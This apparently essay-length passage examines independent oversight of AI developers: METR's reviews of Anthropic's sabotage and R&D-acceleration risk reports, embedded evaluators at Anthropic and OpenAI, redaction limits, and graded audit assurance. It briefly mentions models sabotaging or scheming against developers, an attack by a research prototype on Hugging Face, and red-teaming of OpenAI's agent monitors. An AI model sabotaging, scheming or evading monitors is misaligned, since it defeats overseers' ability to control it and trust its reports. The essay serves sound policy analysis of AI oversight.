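The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. In that group, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, much as restaurant scores in Los Angeles clustered just above the line for an A. Under the new arrangement, false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent:

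29% − 23 points = 6%

Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants in the programme. The arrangement therefore changed what auditors wrote and did not simply attract better ones.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

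Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Other evidence in the study suggests that pay for accuracy helped on its own. Pollution is also unusually easy to audit, because a second person can measure the same chimney a week later. An evaluator judging whether an AI company has its risks under control often has nothing so simple to measure.

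### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports give its evidence that a particular danger from its models is low. METR has reviewed several of these reports and publishes its reviews. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free use of their models.

The first review, in 2025, covered a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". METR read drafts with and without the redactions and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review were revised several times. The revisions probably improved the report, but they also made METR's original objections hard for outsiders to see. In two later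 reviews, METR addressed this by publishing two versions and an appendix explaining the differences.

METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. METR had much more information than the public did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

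METR was far more critical of the next report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of that model or a weaker one causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a poor framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

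METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. This kind of review is useful because it separates whether Anthropic was right from whether Anthropic had shown it. Someone who read only the public report would also have been unlikely to spot the miscounted answer.

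The public version of the August 2026 report leaves a different impression from the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

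The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence may have been accurate, but it hid how close the judgment was. Readers learned this only because METR could see both versions and publish its view.

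### A finding without its evidence

METR's review of the August report was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had a team at the company between 12 August and 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined staff surveys, staffing figures, data on computing power and test results for unreleased models.

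METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

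Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it showed.

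British MPs had no more success. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic has a real reason for secrecy, since a rival could copy whatever is making its research faster, but that reason is weaker when it comes to withholding the evidence from every public body.

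Redactions are not always this damaging. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle when the safety question is also a commercial one, as with the speed of research.

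### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, also points out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator has to be inside the company to see those.

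In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. But unlike a bank regulator, METR can't restrict the company's business and can only publish what it finds.

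OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors. Apollo, METR and the nonprofit Transluce will examine how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. The terms differ considerably from Anthropic's:

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
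|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies equipment and free use of its models | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI gives Transluce computing power, devices and desks |
| Who sets the scope | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, using the access Anthropic gives it | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor and decides on Transluce's requests for more access |
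| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must tell OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays |
| Bad findings | METR will publish its results, and Anthropic can't veto them | Apollo and Transluce will publish, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

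The evaluators' contracts and policies prevent either company from suppressing a report simply because it is unfavourable, but no law requires anyone to publish a bad finding.

Anthropic's written terms look better, but it is too early to know how they work in practice. The categories it can redact include customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. For METR's November report, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much broader category. METR started that work two months before the announcement, so the older terms may have applied. METR's next report should show whether the new categories are as narrow as they sound.

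OpenAI's most troubling term is its restriction on internal-only models, which would cover models like the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar prototype dangerous, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses these limits and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

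According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months. But it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer at Tern, the invented company, tells an evaluator that a monitor was off for two weeks. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator would ask Tern to confirm this. If Tern refused, the evaluator could report the refusal and how it limited the findings. To report the fault itself, the evaluator would need other evidence, such as the monitor's logs. The rule protects Tern from an employee's mistake, but it also gives Tern some control over what the evaluator can publish.

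Critics have focused on what the assessors can't see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

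Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four assessors are good choices and credits OpenAI for bringing them in voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities within that run.

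METR had already done one such exercise at OpenAI. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, found gaps in how the company monitored its internal agents. This gave OpenAI specific problems to fix, as the bank regulators' demands had done for banks in 2014. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

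### What employees can say

Evaluators who have access to documents and logs still need someone to tell them which ones matter. Von Arx told NPR that employees are useful because "they tell you what you're missing."

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to the way of communicating with METR, but that talking to METR was part of the job.

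Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Companies need rules about sensitive information, and an employee who works with evaluators can still break them. But whoever is right, the dismissals may deter other employees. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed will probably tell an evaluator less.

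SB 53 may not help, because it protects employees who report to the Attorney General, and a conversation with METR may not count as such a report. A company could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what its staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues is a simple rule of this kind. OpenAI's approved list is much more restrictive, but it should reassure the people on it.

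### Grading the audit

A company can use the term "independent evaluator" both for a reviewer who spent a few days reading its report and for one who spent eleven weeks in its offices. With graded levels of assurance, readers would know how thorough the check was. Financial auditors already distinguish a full audit from a lighter review in a similar way. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

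Tern's claim that attackers spent 300 hours failing to get past its filter shows why such grades would be useful. The steps below illustrate the idea and are not the levels that Brundage and colleagues define:

| What the evaluator did | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Read Tern's full report | The argument makes sense if the facts are right |
| Also saw logs that Tern selected and interviewed staff | The attacks probably took place, but Tern may have left out a successful one |
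| Chose which logs to inspect, directly from Tern's systems | Tern would have had to falsify its records to hide a success |
| Repeated some of the attacks with its own team | The filter also holds against people Tern did not choose |

If evaluators graded the thoroughness of their reviews on a common scale, a law could require a higher grade for more dangerous models, and a company could not easily pass off a light review as an audit. But readers might take a high grade to mean that the model is safe, when it only means that the review was thorough. The evaluator would therefore need to publish its conclusion beside the grade.

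Standards for outside evaluation are at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for an evaluator's work, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

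A standard could also include surprise repeat checks like Gujarat's, but they would have to be much more frequent. If each reading has a 20 per cent chance of a repeat, the chance that an auditor escapes every one is:

ten false readings: 0.8¹⁰ = 11%

three false readings: 0.8³ = 51%

A pollution auditor takes many readings a year, but an AI evaluator may assess only three models. With so few assessments, a second evaluator would have to repeat at least part of nearly every one. Repetition would work best for tests with a fixed procedure. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that access matters, but so do repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

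### Too few independent experts

All of this assumes that there are enough people who understand the most capable models and don't depend on the companies that make them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR also introduced the idea of safety frameworks, so it has a stake in their reputation.

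METR's reviews are evidence against the strongest form of this criticism. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's evidence inadequate or pointed out the miscounted answer. But METR agreed in both the February and August reviews that the risk was low. Nobody knows how either side would behave if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

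Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because an AI company can still end the access an evaluator needs to do its work. An evaluator that wants to return next year therefore has a reason to soften its criticism. Plants in the Gujarat programme, by contrast, could not dismiss an auditor whose readings they disliked.

Evaluators who take money from the company they evaluate have a more familiar conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, which could greatly increase the supply of evaluators. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in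 customers trusting the models it evaluates. Anthropic's announcement of METR's access sets a stricter ideal, that evaluators should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially.

The experts also move around within a small field. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote calls for stronger outside verification. By the time it came out, one member of its writing group had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Experience inside a company can make someone a better evaluator, but it is harder to criticise a company that might be your next employer. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help if the periods are long enough.

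A public body could copy more of the Gujarat programme by charging developers a levy, choosing the evaluators itself and having a second team repeat some of their work. Only a handful of organisations are qualified, so the same evaluator would soon be assigned to the same company again, and random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat. But the company could no longer pick a lenient evaluator or get rid of a strict one. The European Commission, which can already appoint its own experts, is closer to such a system than California, where legislators removed the audits from SB 53.
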